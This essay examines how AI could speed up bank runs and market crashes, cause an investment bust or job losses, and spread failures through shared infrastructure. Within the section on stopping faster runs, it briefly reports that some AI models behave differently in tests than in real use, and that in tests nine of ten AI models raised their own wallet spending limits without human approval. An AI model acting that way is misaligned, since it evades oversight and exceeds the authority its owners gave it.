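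An investor who runs gets 0 whether or not there is a crisis. An investor who stays pays a cost c, such as the interest on money borrowed to hold an investment, and earns b if there is no crisis. Staying therefore yields b − c without a crisis and −c with one.

Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor has a private estimate of it and runs if that estimate is below a certain cutoff. An investor whose estimate is right at the cutoff cannot tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates, so she treats every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. From her position, the chance that the system survives is θ itself. Staying is then worth θb − c on average, which is zero when

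θ* = c/b

A crisis occurs whenever θ is below θ*. With c = 3 and b = 10, for example, θ* is 0.3.

AI enters the model in three ways. First, it gives investors better estimates of θ, which leaves θ* unchanged but makes investors behave more alike. Suppose a small shock lowers θ to 0.35. With poor information, some investors would underestimate θ and run unnecessarily, but with very good information nobody runs. If a larger shock lowers θ to 0.25, some investors with poor information would overestimate θ and stay, but with very good information everyone runs. The same AI systems can therefore prevent runs after a small shock and cause more investors to run after a large one.

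AI systems also tend to learn from the same data. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that banks buy much of their market data from a few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, and may settle on similar models because these work well. If shared information is precise enough compared with private information, the model can have several outcomes for the same θ, and a public signal such as a rumour can determine whether a run occurs. Better private estimates counteract this effect by making a single outcome more likely. The paper assumes, but doesn't measure, that AI improves shared information more than private information.

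Finally, AI systems are faster. In the model, they always succeed when they try to run, while people succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

A failed withdrawal does no damage, so slow investors unintentionally protect the system. With c/b = 0.3 and p = 0.5, θ* is 0.15 if all the investors are people, 0.225 if half are AI systems and 0.3 if all are. If every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, replacing all the people with AI systems doubles the chance of a crisis from 15% to 30%.

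The danger from this third effect depends on how slowly people react now. If p is already 0.95, replacing every person with an AI system raises θ* only from 0.285 to 0.3. Phone banking has probably brought p close to that level for depositors who pay attention, although most do not check their bank's health overnight, as an agent could.

### From the model to a crisis in minutes

Danielsson and Uthemann expect that crises which once took days or weeks may now take minutes or hours. They argue that the first investors to sell get the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so investors who can act sooner will. The faster timing is an inference, because their model does not include time. Every investor chooses once, and the equations show how weak the system must be for a run to occur, but not how long the run lasts. The paper also gives no estimates of the parameters b, c, p or μ for any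 real market.

The paper also argues, separately from its equations, that AI may be least reliable when the most depends on it. Financial firms first give AI simple, repetitive tasks, and as it does these well they trust it with larger decisions. But each crisis differs from earlier ones in its details, and past data can't show how future politicians and regulators will react. The argument is plausible, though human traders have the same difficulty with unprecedented events, and the paper does not compare the two.

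### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known fast crash involved much simpler programs than today's AI. According to the US market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, an investment firm started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. When other computers began trading the contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

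The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in them for five seconds, and then the price steadied and began to rise. Individual shares kept falling for a little longer. The Dow Jones index reached its lowest point at about 2:47, down almost 1,000 points, or 9%, on the day. Twenty minutes later it had regained most of the sudden drop, and it closed about 3% down. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, some as low as a cent a share.

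Prices recovered long before anyone understood the crash. The regulators' report appeared almost five months later, and US prosecutors did not charge Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash through fake orders until 2015. How much he contributed is still disputed, as is the role of fast traders. Danielsson and Uthemann blame simple algorithms that withdrew from the market at the same time. But Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017), which Danielsson and Uthemann cite, that the most active high-frequency traders in the futures market did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

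The Flash Crash shows that a market can fall too fast for people to respond and still recover the same afternoon. Buyers had good reason to return as soon as they noticed how cheap the shares were, because the companies were as sound at 2:47 as they had been at 2:30, which will not be true in every crash.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds worth $21 billion at a loss of $1.8 billion after tax and needed to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Many of its customers were technology start-ups with the same backers, who told them to withdraw their money. Deposit insurance gave them little reason to stay, because about 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit.

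Customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on Thursday, March 9, 2023, almost a quarter of the $173 billion it had held in deposits at the end of 2022. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, but regulators closed it that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual's depositors withdrew $16.7 billion, about 9% of its deposits, in the ten days before it failed in September 2008.

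On Sunday 12 March the US government guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, and customers could use their money on Monday. The government did not rescue the shareholders, and the bank's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 17 March. People had carried out the whole run, mostly by phone and computer, so a bank can lose most of its deposits in two days without AI agents.

The runs also spread to other banks, where they were slower but no easier to stop. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with First Republic, another Californian bank, on 16 March to restore confidence in it, but it failed on 1 May.

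### Simulated runs with AI investors

In a working paper that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, replaced human investors with AI in a simulated investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can redeem their shares early for 1 each. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, and the cost falls on those who stay. An investor who stays receives

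2θ (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where W is the number of others who redeem, and θ now measures the strength of the economy from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 do and about 0.79 if 29 do. Below θ = 0.5 redeeming is always better, and above about 0.77 staying is. In between, each investor's best choice depends on the others.

One group of investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error, and practised for 500,000 rounds. The others were copies of a large language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received a description of the game and reasoned about it without practice. The researchers queried each copy separately and read its written reasoning.

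When every investor had the value of θ, the Q-learning investors coordinated almost perfectly, all redeeming when it was below about 0.56 and all staying invested when it was above. In the middle range of θ, only some of the language-model investors redeemed, even though all had received identical instructions. Some predicted that the rest would choose what was best for the group, while others prepared for the worst.

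The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The language-model investors behaved almost exactly as before. But the Q-learning investors came to redeem at almost every value of θ, even where staying was better on average whatever the others did. A default taught them to avoid staying, which left them few chances to learn that it usually paid. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a shorter account of the results, calls this outcome a "lose-lose".

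When each investor instead received a slightly different private estimate of θ, the language-model investors all reasoned that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and their behaviour closely matched the theory. The Q-learning investors redeemed too often when the estimates were noisy, but they did not all redeem.

These results support only part of Danielsson and Uthemann's argument about shared data. The Q-learning investors moved together, and in the default experiment this hurt them. But copies of one language model disagreed even when they had the same information, so a bank can't assume that customers with the same AI assistant will all leave at once. That disagreement might disappear if every copy read a headline about what to expect. Anand and colleagues tested only one language model, and their simulation measures how many investors leave, not how quickly.

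### What central banks expect

Central bankers take the danger seriously but describe it mostly as a future risk. In the 30 June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that consumers mostly use agents for recommendations and still make the payments themselves. She warned that both could change quickly, and that agents reacting the same way to the same trigger could make prices swing further in a crisis. But her most immediate worry was cyberattacks.

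The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that investors have greatly increased their use of borrowed money in stock markets. A fall in prices can force these investors to sell at once. The report still concludes that the British financial system is resilient. According to the trade association UK Finance (2026), the report also warns that the most advanced AI could leave less time to fix software flaws and make disruptions more likely.

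Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve who led its review of the Silicon Valley Bank failure, is more concerned with deposits. He spoke about AI in Milan on 16 November in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026). Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports his warning that AI agents could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move their owners' money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run might take minutes, too fast for banks to find cash or regulators to step in.

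Barr also said that large banks already see AI agents try to act on customers' accounts when the bank can't tell whether the customer agreed. He didn't say how many cases there were or name any banks, so the scale is unknown. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of contacts in the Federal Reserve's latest survey cited AI as a notable risk to the financial system. Those contacts were also thinking of cyberattacks and the finances of AI companies, so the figure doesn't measure how many expect runs by AI agents.

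Six weeks earlier, Crosman (2026) had reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made such a run unlikely any time soon. Most people leave their money where it is even when another bank pays more. This inertia is good evidence about the next year or two, when customers would still have to choose an agent, connect it to their accounts and let it move money. It is weaker evidence about the period after many have done so, because customers who never change their agent's settings would leave it free to move their money.

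### Ways to stop a faster run

A trading halt gives people time to think, and the five-second pause in 2010 seems to have been long enough. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and the index passed its earlier peak that August. But investors who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January trading ended less than half an hour after the market opened, and regulators suspended the rule that night.

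Danielsson and Uthemann fear that AI systems could learn to anticipate trading halts and avoid them by trading in other markets. A halt that covers several markets would be harder to avoid. Breeden raises the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

Governments can also halt withdrawals, but this is much more disruptive because people need their bank accounts to buy food and pay wages. President Roosevelt closed every American bank on 6 March 1933 and began reopening the sound ones a week later. Within two weeks of the first reopenings, people had put back more than half of the cash they had withdrawn, though many weaker banks never reopened.

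Central bank lending addresses the cause of a run more directly. In the example of 100 depositors, suppose the central bank lends against the bank's loans at their full value. If 80 people withdraw their money, the bank borrows $60,000 instead of selling $80,000 of loans for $60,000. When borrowers repay next year, the bank can repay the central bank and still give the other 20 depositors their $1,000 each, if we ignore interest, so nobody has a reason to withdraw early.

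An emergency loan has to reach a bank in time to stop a run. Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared properly to borrow from the Federal Reserve and struggled to move enough securities there as the run began. Danielsson and Uthemann propose lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount. AI systems that know about it would have no reason to bet on a larger fall. However, automatic lending leaves no time to check whether a bank is merely short of cash, so a loan might go to one whose losses already exceed its capital. Investors who expect a rescue may also take greater risks. Requiring banks to pledge good assets in advance would reduce both problems without slowing the loan.

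Danielsson and Uthemann also want supervisors to have AI systems that can query private firms' AI systems directly. A supervisor could ask how each firm's system would respond to a planned rescue, combine the answers, and ask again with the combined result until the answers stopped changing. The Bank of England has done something similar with people, but more slowly and in only two rounds. It is now working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to simulate what makes AI agents follow one another.

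These simulations would help most with problems supervisors can anticipate. If AI is least reliable in an unprecedented crisis, as Danielsson and Uthemann argue, a supervisor's system would be unreliable then too. Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, so a trading system's answers may not match what it does in a panic.

Barr proposes that banks check each agent's identity, obtain the customer's consent for each action and place technical limits on what an agent can do. A daily limit on transfers would slow a run whatever the agents decided, if the bank enforced it. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* reports that in tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on digital wallets without human approval.

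If a bank stops working anyway, another could take over its basic functions. Breeden points to Ukraine's 2022 Power Banking programme, in which banks keep certain branches open during blackouts and serve one another's customers. She suggests considering similar arrangements for cyberattacks, along with completely separate backup systems. People could then still get cash and make payments while engineers repaired the failed bank's systems. This would require up-to-date copies of the customers' records and a bank that still works, which may be hard to find if all the banks rely on the same failed cloud supplier.

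### Whether a faster crash is harder to reverse

Speed alone has not made crashes harder to reverse. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss, yet it regained its earlier peak within two years. The decline that began in 1929 took almost three years, and the index did not return to its 1929 peak until 1954. The recoveries differed mostly because of what happened outside the stock market. Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, while in 1987 the Federal Reserve promised to lend, and the crash did not cause a wave of bank failures. A very short crash may do less harm than a long one, because few companies have time to cancel an investment or dismiss staff before prices recover.

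Prices and deposits are also unusually easy to restore, since both are entries in records. An exchange can cancel trades, and a government can guarantee deposits within a weekend, though these powers have limits. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $440 million. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six of the roughly 150 stocks involved. Investors rescued Knight within days, but it lost its independence the following year.

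A faster crash is harder to reverse when it bankrupts firms before help can reach them. A firm that trades with borrowed money may have to repay within hours of a fall in prices. If it can't, its creditors sell its assets, and its owners are not helped if prices recover the next day. A government can't restore the firm as it was by decree, because other people now own its assets and its staff may have left.

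When a bank fails, another bank can often take over its business. First Citizens, a bank from North Carolina, bought most of what remained of Silicon Valley Bank, and the branches opened under their new owner on 27 March 2023, seventeen days after regulators had closed the bank. If similar AI systems drained deposits from hundreds of banks in the same hour, there might be no buyer healthy enough to take them over, and the government would have to run them until it could find new owners.

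## Whether an AI-driven economic crisis could cause permanent losses

A government can reopen a failed bank within days, but the economy usually takes years to recover and may never return to its old trend. AI could cause lasting losses through an investment bust if it falls short of investors' expectations, or through job losses if it meets them.

### How complete economic recovery usually is

In *Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied 100 severe banking crises. They found that income per person took about eight years on average to regain its former level, with a median of about six and a half. In 45% of cases, income began to recover and then fell again.

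In *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2008), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena used data from 190 countries for 1960 to 2001 to examine whether economies return to their old output trend after a crisis. They estimated how a crisis changed growth in that year and in later years, then added up the changes over a decade. Economies rarely grew fast enough afterward to rejoin the trend. Ten years after a banking crisis, output was still about 7.5% below where it would otherwise have been, and ten years after a currency crisis it was about 4% below. Countries recovered more after civil wars, regaining about half of the initial loss.

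Slow growth can also cause banking crises, so the crises may not have caused the whole loss. But Cerra and Saxena found that forecasters were usually too optimistic before banking crises, which makes it less likely that banks failed because people already expected a slump.

*Inflation and Activity* (2015), by Olivier Blanchard, Eugenio Cerutti and Lawrence Summers, reports a similar pattern in 122 recessions in 23 rich countries. Output stayed below its earlier trend after about two thirds of them. The trend is hard to measure, because a boom just before a recession makes it look steeper than it was. Some economies recover fully. US output fell by more than a quarter after 1929 and was back on its earlier trend by the early 1940s, although by then the country was mobilizing for war.

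The economy that loses 10% of its output and then grows by 2% a year, as before, regains its old level after t years, where

0.9 × 1.02^t = 1

so t = ln(1/0.9)/ln(1.02), or about 5.3 years. By then the old trend has reached 111. The economy reaches every later level of output 5.3 years late. The table compares this with a crisis that also lowers growth to 1.5% a year.

| Years after the crisis | No crisis | 10% loss, then 2% growth | 10% loss, then 1.5% growth |
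|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 5.3 | 111 | 100 | 97 |
| 20 | 149 | 134 | 121 |
| 50 | 269 | 242 | 189 |

A permanent gap in output costs far more than a temporary one. If we discount future losses at 5% a year, staying 10% below a trend that grows by 2% a year costs 0.1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 3.3 years of output. A 10% gap that closes steadily over five years costs about a quarter of a year's output.

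Yet even with slower growth, this society is almost twice as rich after 50 years as it was before the crisis. A society can permanently lose output without permanently losing the ability to recover. Greek output, for example, fell by about a quarter between 2007 and 2013 and was still below its 2007 level in 2024, but Greece kept its universities, power stations and elections, and its economy began to grow again.

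### The AI investment boom

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, expects the five companies that run the largest data centres, including Amazon and Microsoft, to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026. In its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the BIS compares the boom with the canal and railway manias of the 1830s and 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Each began with a real technical breakthrough, attracted more money than the returns justified, and ended in a recession.

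The BIS suggests that hyperscalers may be overspending because each believes that only a few companies will end up with most of the market. If five companies each spent $300 billion to win a market worth $1 trillion, they would lose $500 billion between them, even if the winner made a large profit. In the BIS's model of such a contest, the sector's total gain shrinks as spending rises, and can become a loss if AI proves less productive than investors hope.

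The hyperscalers at first paid for most of this from their own income. In January a BIS bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), predicted that they would rely more on debt, but judged that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". Borrowing has since grown quickly. By October, companies had issued $680 billion of debt for data centres and other advanced computing, about five times as much as in all of 2023, according to the US Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report* (reported in Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). Such borrowing now makes up nearly a third of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6%.

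Debt matters because borrowers may miss payments if their investments disappoint. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied housing and share-price bubbles in 17 countries over 140 years and found that recessions were deeper and recoveries slower when borrowing had grown rapidly during the bubble. If a company builds a data centre that nobody uses, its shareholders lose money. If it borrowed to build it, its lenders may lose money too, and may then have less to lend to everyone else.

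Much of the financial commitment by large technology companies doesn't appear as debt. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that seven of these companies had more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments in the second quarter, and almost $1 trillion more in leases that had not yet begun. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these obligations have grown faster than the companies' debt.

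The total is the maximum possible loss, not a forecast. For example, a chip maker might guarantee that chips worth $10 billion today will still be worth $4 billion in three years. If demand stays strong, the guarantee costs it nothing. If the chips fetch only $1 billion, it owes $3 billion. It will probably owe money on its other guarantees at the same time, because a glut lowers the price of all such chips.

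Companies also finance their own customers, a practice called circular financing. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI start-up and the start-up spends the money on that company's chips, the chip maker records $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid anything. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*, Federal Reserve governor Barr said that hyperscalers and chip makers had invested more than $100 billion in AI laboratories and cloud start-ups. These investments are a small part of the investors' assets, but the start-ups depend on them.

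According to the Federal Reserve, circular financing could either limit a bust or make it worse. Schroeder explains that the largest companies might absorb the losses and protect everyone else, but their exposure could also be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets show.

### How a bust could spread

Suppose that AI start-ups earn much less than they expected, so they stop renting computing power and hyperscalers cancel new data centres. The engineering and construction firms that build these centres, whose finances the BIS describes as comparatively weak, would suffer first. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money to companies without going through a bank, would also have loans at risk. Over the past five years, these funds have quadrupled their lending to the AI and information technology sectors, to about 15% of their portfolios.

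Small investors have already asked to withdraw money from some of these funds, and some funds have sold assets to pay them. In a bust, more withdrawals could force more sales, as in a bank run. The funds also lend to small and medium-sized firms that have nothing to do with AI, so the failure of a data centre might leave a restaurant chain unable to renew a loan. Insurers and pension funds could also lose money. The European Central Bank has warned that they would be especially exposed in the euro area if private credit paid for much more of the boom, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

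Falling share prices would spread the losses further, especially if hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares were forced to sell. In August, Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that a disorderly fall in markets could cross borders. Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies. Roland (2026) reports in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* that he was less worried about borrowing alone than about borrowing combined with high prices and with AI and technology companies' growing investments in one another.

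Households would then spend less. If American households lost $20 trillion on shares and cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $600 billion, or about 2% of US output. Foreign households would lose money too, because US shares make up about 64% of a widely used global index.

Banks would be the main defence against a wider crisis. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, their financing vehicles and electricity suppliers, according to Mint. A 20% loss on that exposure would be about $200 billion. In its 2025 stress test, the Federal Reserve estimated that 22 large banks could lose more than $550 billion in a severe recession and still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks could therefore probably withstand the direct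 losses from AI, although other borrowers would be defaulting at the same time.

Barr was also "less concerned about direct losses" because debt still funds only a limited part of the boom, and he called the high capital of major banks a "bulwark against spillovers", Asianet Newsable reports. The BIS calls the past decade's gains in bank resilience "encouraging, but not self-sustaining" and warns governments against loosening the rules that produced them. It adds that banks lend to private credit funds and are also linked to them through insurers, and that outsiders can't easily see how much the banks could lose.

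Governments could borrow to support the economy, but many already have large debts. Excluding interest payments and the effects of the business cycle, advanced economies have run average deficits of 1.9% of output since 2022, compared with 1.1% over the previous two decades. Another BIS publication, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), warns that government bonds may fall in value more often and more sharply. Such a fall would raise the cost of new borrowing just when a government needed money for a rescue.

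A government's room to respond can matter more than the original shock. In *Why Some Times Are Different* (2018), Christina Romer and David Romer studied financial crises in 24 advanced economies. Output fell by less than 1% in countries with low public debt and a central bank that could still cut interest rates, but by almost 10% in countries with neither. Today many central banks could cut rates, though they might hesitate if inflation were high. But public debt leaves governments less room to respond than they once had.

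Some of what an AI boom built would remain useful after a bust. Britain kept its railways after the railway mania, and the fibre-optic cables whose cost bankrupted telecom companies after 2000 later carried cheap internet traffic. Data-centre buildings and power lines may also last for decades, but companies typically write off their servers after five or six years. An AI bust would therefore leave less of lasting use per pound spent than the railway mania did.

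The bust may not happen. 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report, notes that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow has reduced their need to borrow, at least until this year. Barr thinks demand for AI may grow enough to use everything companies are building. If it does not, the most likely result is a recession, after which output stays several percent below its old trend. That loss would be serious and possibly permanent, but engineers, factories and farms would still be there.

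### Why stronger demand might not restore jobs

In an ordinary recession, firms lay off workers because customers buy less. A central bank can lower interest rates, or a government can spend more, until customers return and firms need the workers again. These measures work less well if a machine has taken over the job.

Suppose an insurance clerk charges $20 to process a claim and an AI system costs $2. If claims double, the insurer uses the system twice as much. The clerk can compete only by charging less than $2 or by doing something the system does badly. Extra spending would still create jobs elsewhere, such as for roofers who repair insured houses. But a clerk may need years of training to become a roofer, and shortages of roofers would push up prices long before every clerk had found work.

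In the past, new kinds of work replaced much of the work that machines took over. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and colleagues, estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs in categories that did not exist in 1940. The BIS doubts that this will happen as easily again, because AI competes with people's ability to think, and workers displaced by earlier machines relied on that ability to move into better jobs.

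Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, people may still find work. Computing power is limited, and what is used to answer letters can't also be used to design drugs, so the owners of an AI system may do better to leave the letters to people. This principle, called comparative advantage, ensures that people have useful work as long as computing power is scarce, but it doesn't ensure that the work pays enough to live on. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs in 1960, but tractors did it so cheaply that a horse's work was rarely worth the cost of its feed. Unlike horses, people can vote and own shares in the companies whose machines replace them.

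Workers could lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. A strike costs an employer little if software can do the work, and the threat of replacement may be enough to hold down wages. England's workers gained after the Black Death because labour had become scarce, and AI could have the opposite effect by providing an abundant substitute for workers.

The BIS simulates four ways in which AI might affect growth. In the first, output keeps growing by about 2% a year, and in the second, AI raises this rate by a fixed amount. In the third, AI helps to develop better AI, growth accelerates and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the fourth, which the BIS calls a "demand bottleneck", growth first rises and then falls below its old rate. Workers spend most of what they earn, so firms lose customers as workers' incomes fall, and eventually firms no longer profit from inventing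 and automating more.

The fourth outcome, a permanent economic loss without a crash, depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check, such as how much AI companies rely on spending by ordinary consumers and how quickly competition reduces their profits. If the BIS is right about the cause, giving displaced workers money to spend would also help firms.

### What the employment figures show

The best evidence of AI displacing workers concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers. They compared workers of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and adjusted for changes at each firm so that one company's bad year would not distort the result. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as programming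 and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to that of workers the same age in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the most exposed jobs had mostly kept them.

The gap has since grown to 19%, according to an August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. AI may not be the whole cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the decline began, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The first paper found a similar decline when technology firms were excluded, so their hiring can't explain all of it.

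Other studies find little effect. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, found that the mix of occupations among American workers was changing only slightly faster than when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT appeared. The earlier Danish payroll study by Humlum and Vestergaard also suggests little effect. Barr said in September 2026 that AI had not yet materially affected the labour market but that governments and firms should prepare (Campbell, 2026, *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*).

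These findings are compatible, because a large effect on a small group hardly changes the total. If workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, losing 19% of them lowers total employment by less than 0.4%. Total employment would fall much more if the decline spread to people aged 30 to 50.

The BIS also finds that AI has not displaced workers on a large scale. But American industries more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth and slower employment growth than others, and more companies now tell investors they plan to replace labour. Both are weak evidence of displacement. The BIS measures an industry's exposure by its share of data scientists, so the differences in growth may reflect other features of these industries more than AI, and executives have reason to promise investors savings that they may not achieve.

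### Whether higher output could pay for the losses

If AI raises total output, the winners could in principle compensate everyone who loses and still be better off. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz discuss when this works in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019). In a hypothetical example, AI raises output by 30% but halves labour's share of it, so total labour income falls by 35%.

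| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 130 |
| Wages | 60 | 39 |
| Profits and other income from capital | 40 | 91 |
| Tax revenue, at 30% of wages and 15% of capital income | 24 | 25.4 |

Workers lose 21 and owners gain 51, so the government could take 21 from the owners to compensate the workers and still leave the owners 30 better off than before. At the old tax rates, however, the government has only 1.4 more to spend, while many more people need help. Income and payroll taxes provide more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages, so the United States would probably have to tax capital more heavily. If labour's share halved without any growth in output, the government would have to take the owners' entire gain to compensate workers fully.

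The gains may also go to a different country from the job losses. The Philippines has about 1.8 million workers in call centres and other outsourced services. If American AI systems replaced them, most of the profits would be in the United States, where the Philippine government can't tax them.

Governments can redistribute quickly when they want to. In 2020 the United States sent cash to most households and raised unemployment benefits. Poverty fell from about 12% to 9%, by a measure that counts these payments, even though millions had lost their jobs. But the federal government borrowed the money and stopped most of the payments within two years. It did much less for workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports after 2000. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the places most exposed to these imports still had lower employment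 in 2019, and that government payments had replaced only a small part of the lost income. Compensation for AI would have to last for decades, and workers who can no longer strike may find it harder to make governments continue it.

Without redistribution, workers may have to wait a long time for their share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages later grew about as fast as output, but by then two generations had lived through the delay. Factories still needed large numbers of people when wage growth picked up, but firms that use AI may not.

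Even if displaced workers received a generous income, society could become less able to recover from a different crisis. Young clerks and programmers learn by doing simple tasks, which are often the first that firms give to AI. If firms stop hiring beginners, experienced workers will preserve the old skills for a few decades and then retire. If the AI systems failed after that, firms could not quickly hire replacements, even with extra money, because new workers would need training first.

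## How failures spread through shared infrastructure

If most firms rely on a few AI systems, a fault in one could reach thousands of firms on the same day. The modern argument's third premise is that shocks will hit more places at once and leave fewer unharmed regions to send help. A shock can spread in two ways. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a power line shuts down and the current it was carrying overloads another. In a common-mode failure, many parts fail together because they share a supplier, a model or a flaw.

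### How far a cascade goes

Suppose each failure directly causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R more, these cause R² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The sum is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99, so small increases in R matter most when R is already close to 1. When R is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, and only the number of parts in the system limits the expected damage.

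Even when each failure causes more than one other on average, some cascades die out by chance. If the number of further failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, about 42% of cascades stop early and the rest grow until few parts remain to fail. Such a system has about a 7% chance of surviving three faults in a row, and the fourth could still bring most of it down.

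R can also rise during a cascade, because the remaining servers have to take on the work of those that fail. If a fifth of the servers fail and demand stays the same, each remaining server has 25% more work. If four fifths fail, each has five times its original work.

In a common-mode failure, many systems fail at once from a shared cause, without one failure triggering the next. Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals loses its records system on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, on average one hospital is down each day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 1,000 use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, the average number of failures is the same, but they all happen on one day in 1,000, when no hospital can help another.

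### Two networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues calculated what happens to two networks that depend on each other in this way (*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010).

In their model, every power station has one partner in the computer network, and neither works without the other. Within each network, links join the nodes at random, with an average of k links per node. To work, a node must also stay connected to the main cluster of its own network. When some power stations are destroyed at random, their partner computers stop, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers stop too, and so do their partner power stations. The failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes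 lose their connection.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and P the share that still work at the end. For one network alone,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. When two networks depend on each other, a node and its partner both need such a link, so the bracket is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The pair breaks down abruptly because of the square. When P is small, the bracket is close to kP, so one network can sustain even a tiny working cluster as long as pk is above 1. In the pair, the right-hand side is close to pk²P², which is much smaller than P, so a small cluster shrinks to nothing.

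As p falls, the working part of a single network shrinks smoothly, reaching zero at p = 1/k. The pair fails at p = 2.4554/k, when a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes is still working. (The abstract of the 2009 version prints 2.445 instead of 2.4554, the value the equations give.) The table shows both cases for k = 4.

| Nodes that survive the initial damage | Still working in one network | Still working in two dependent networks |
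|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
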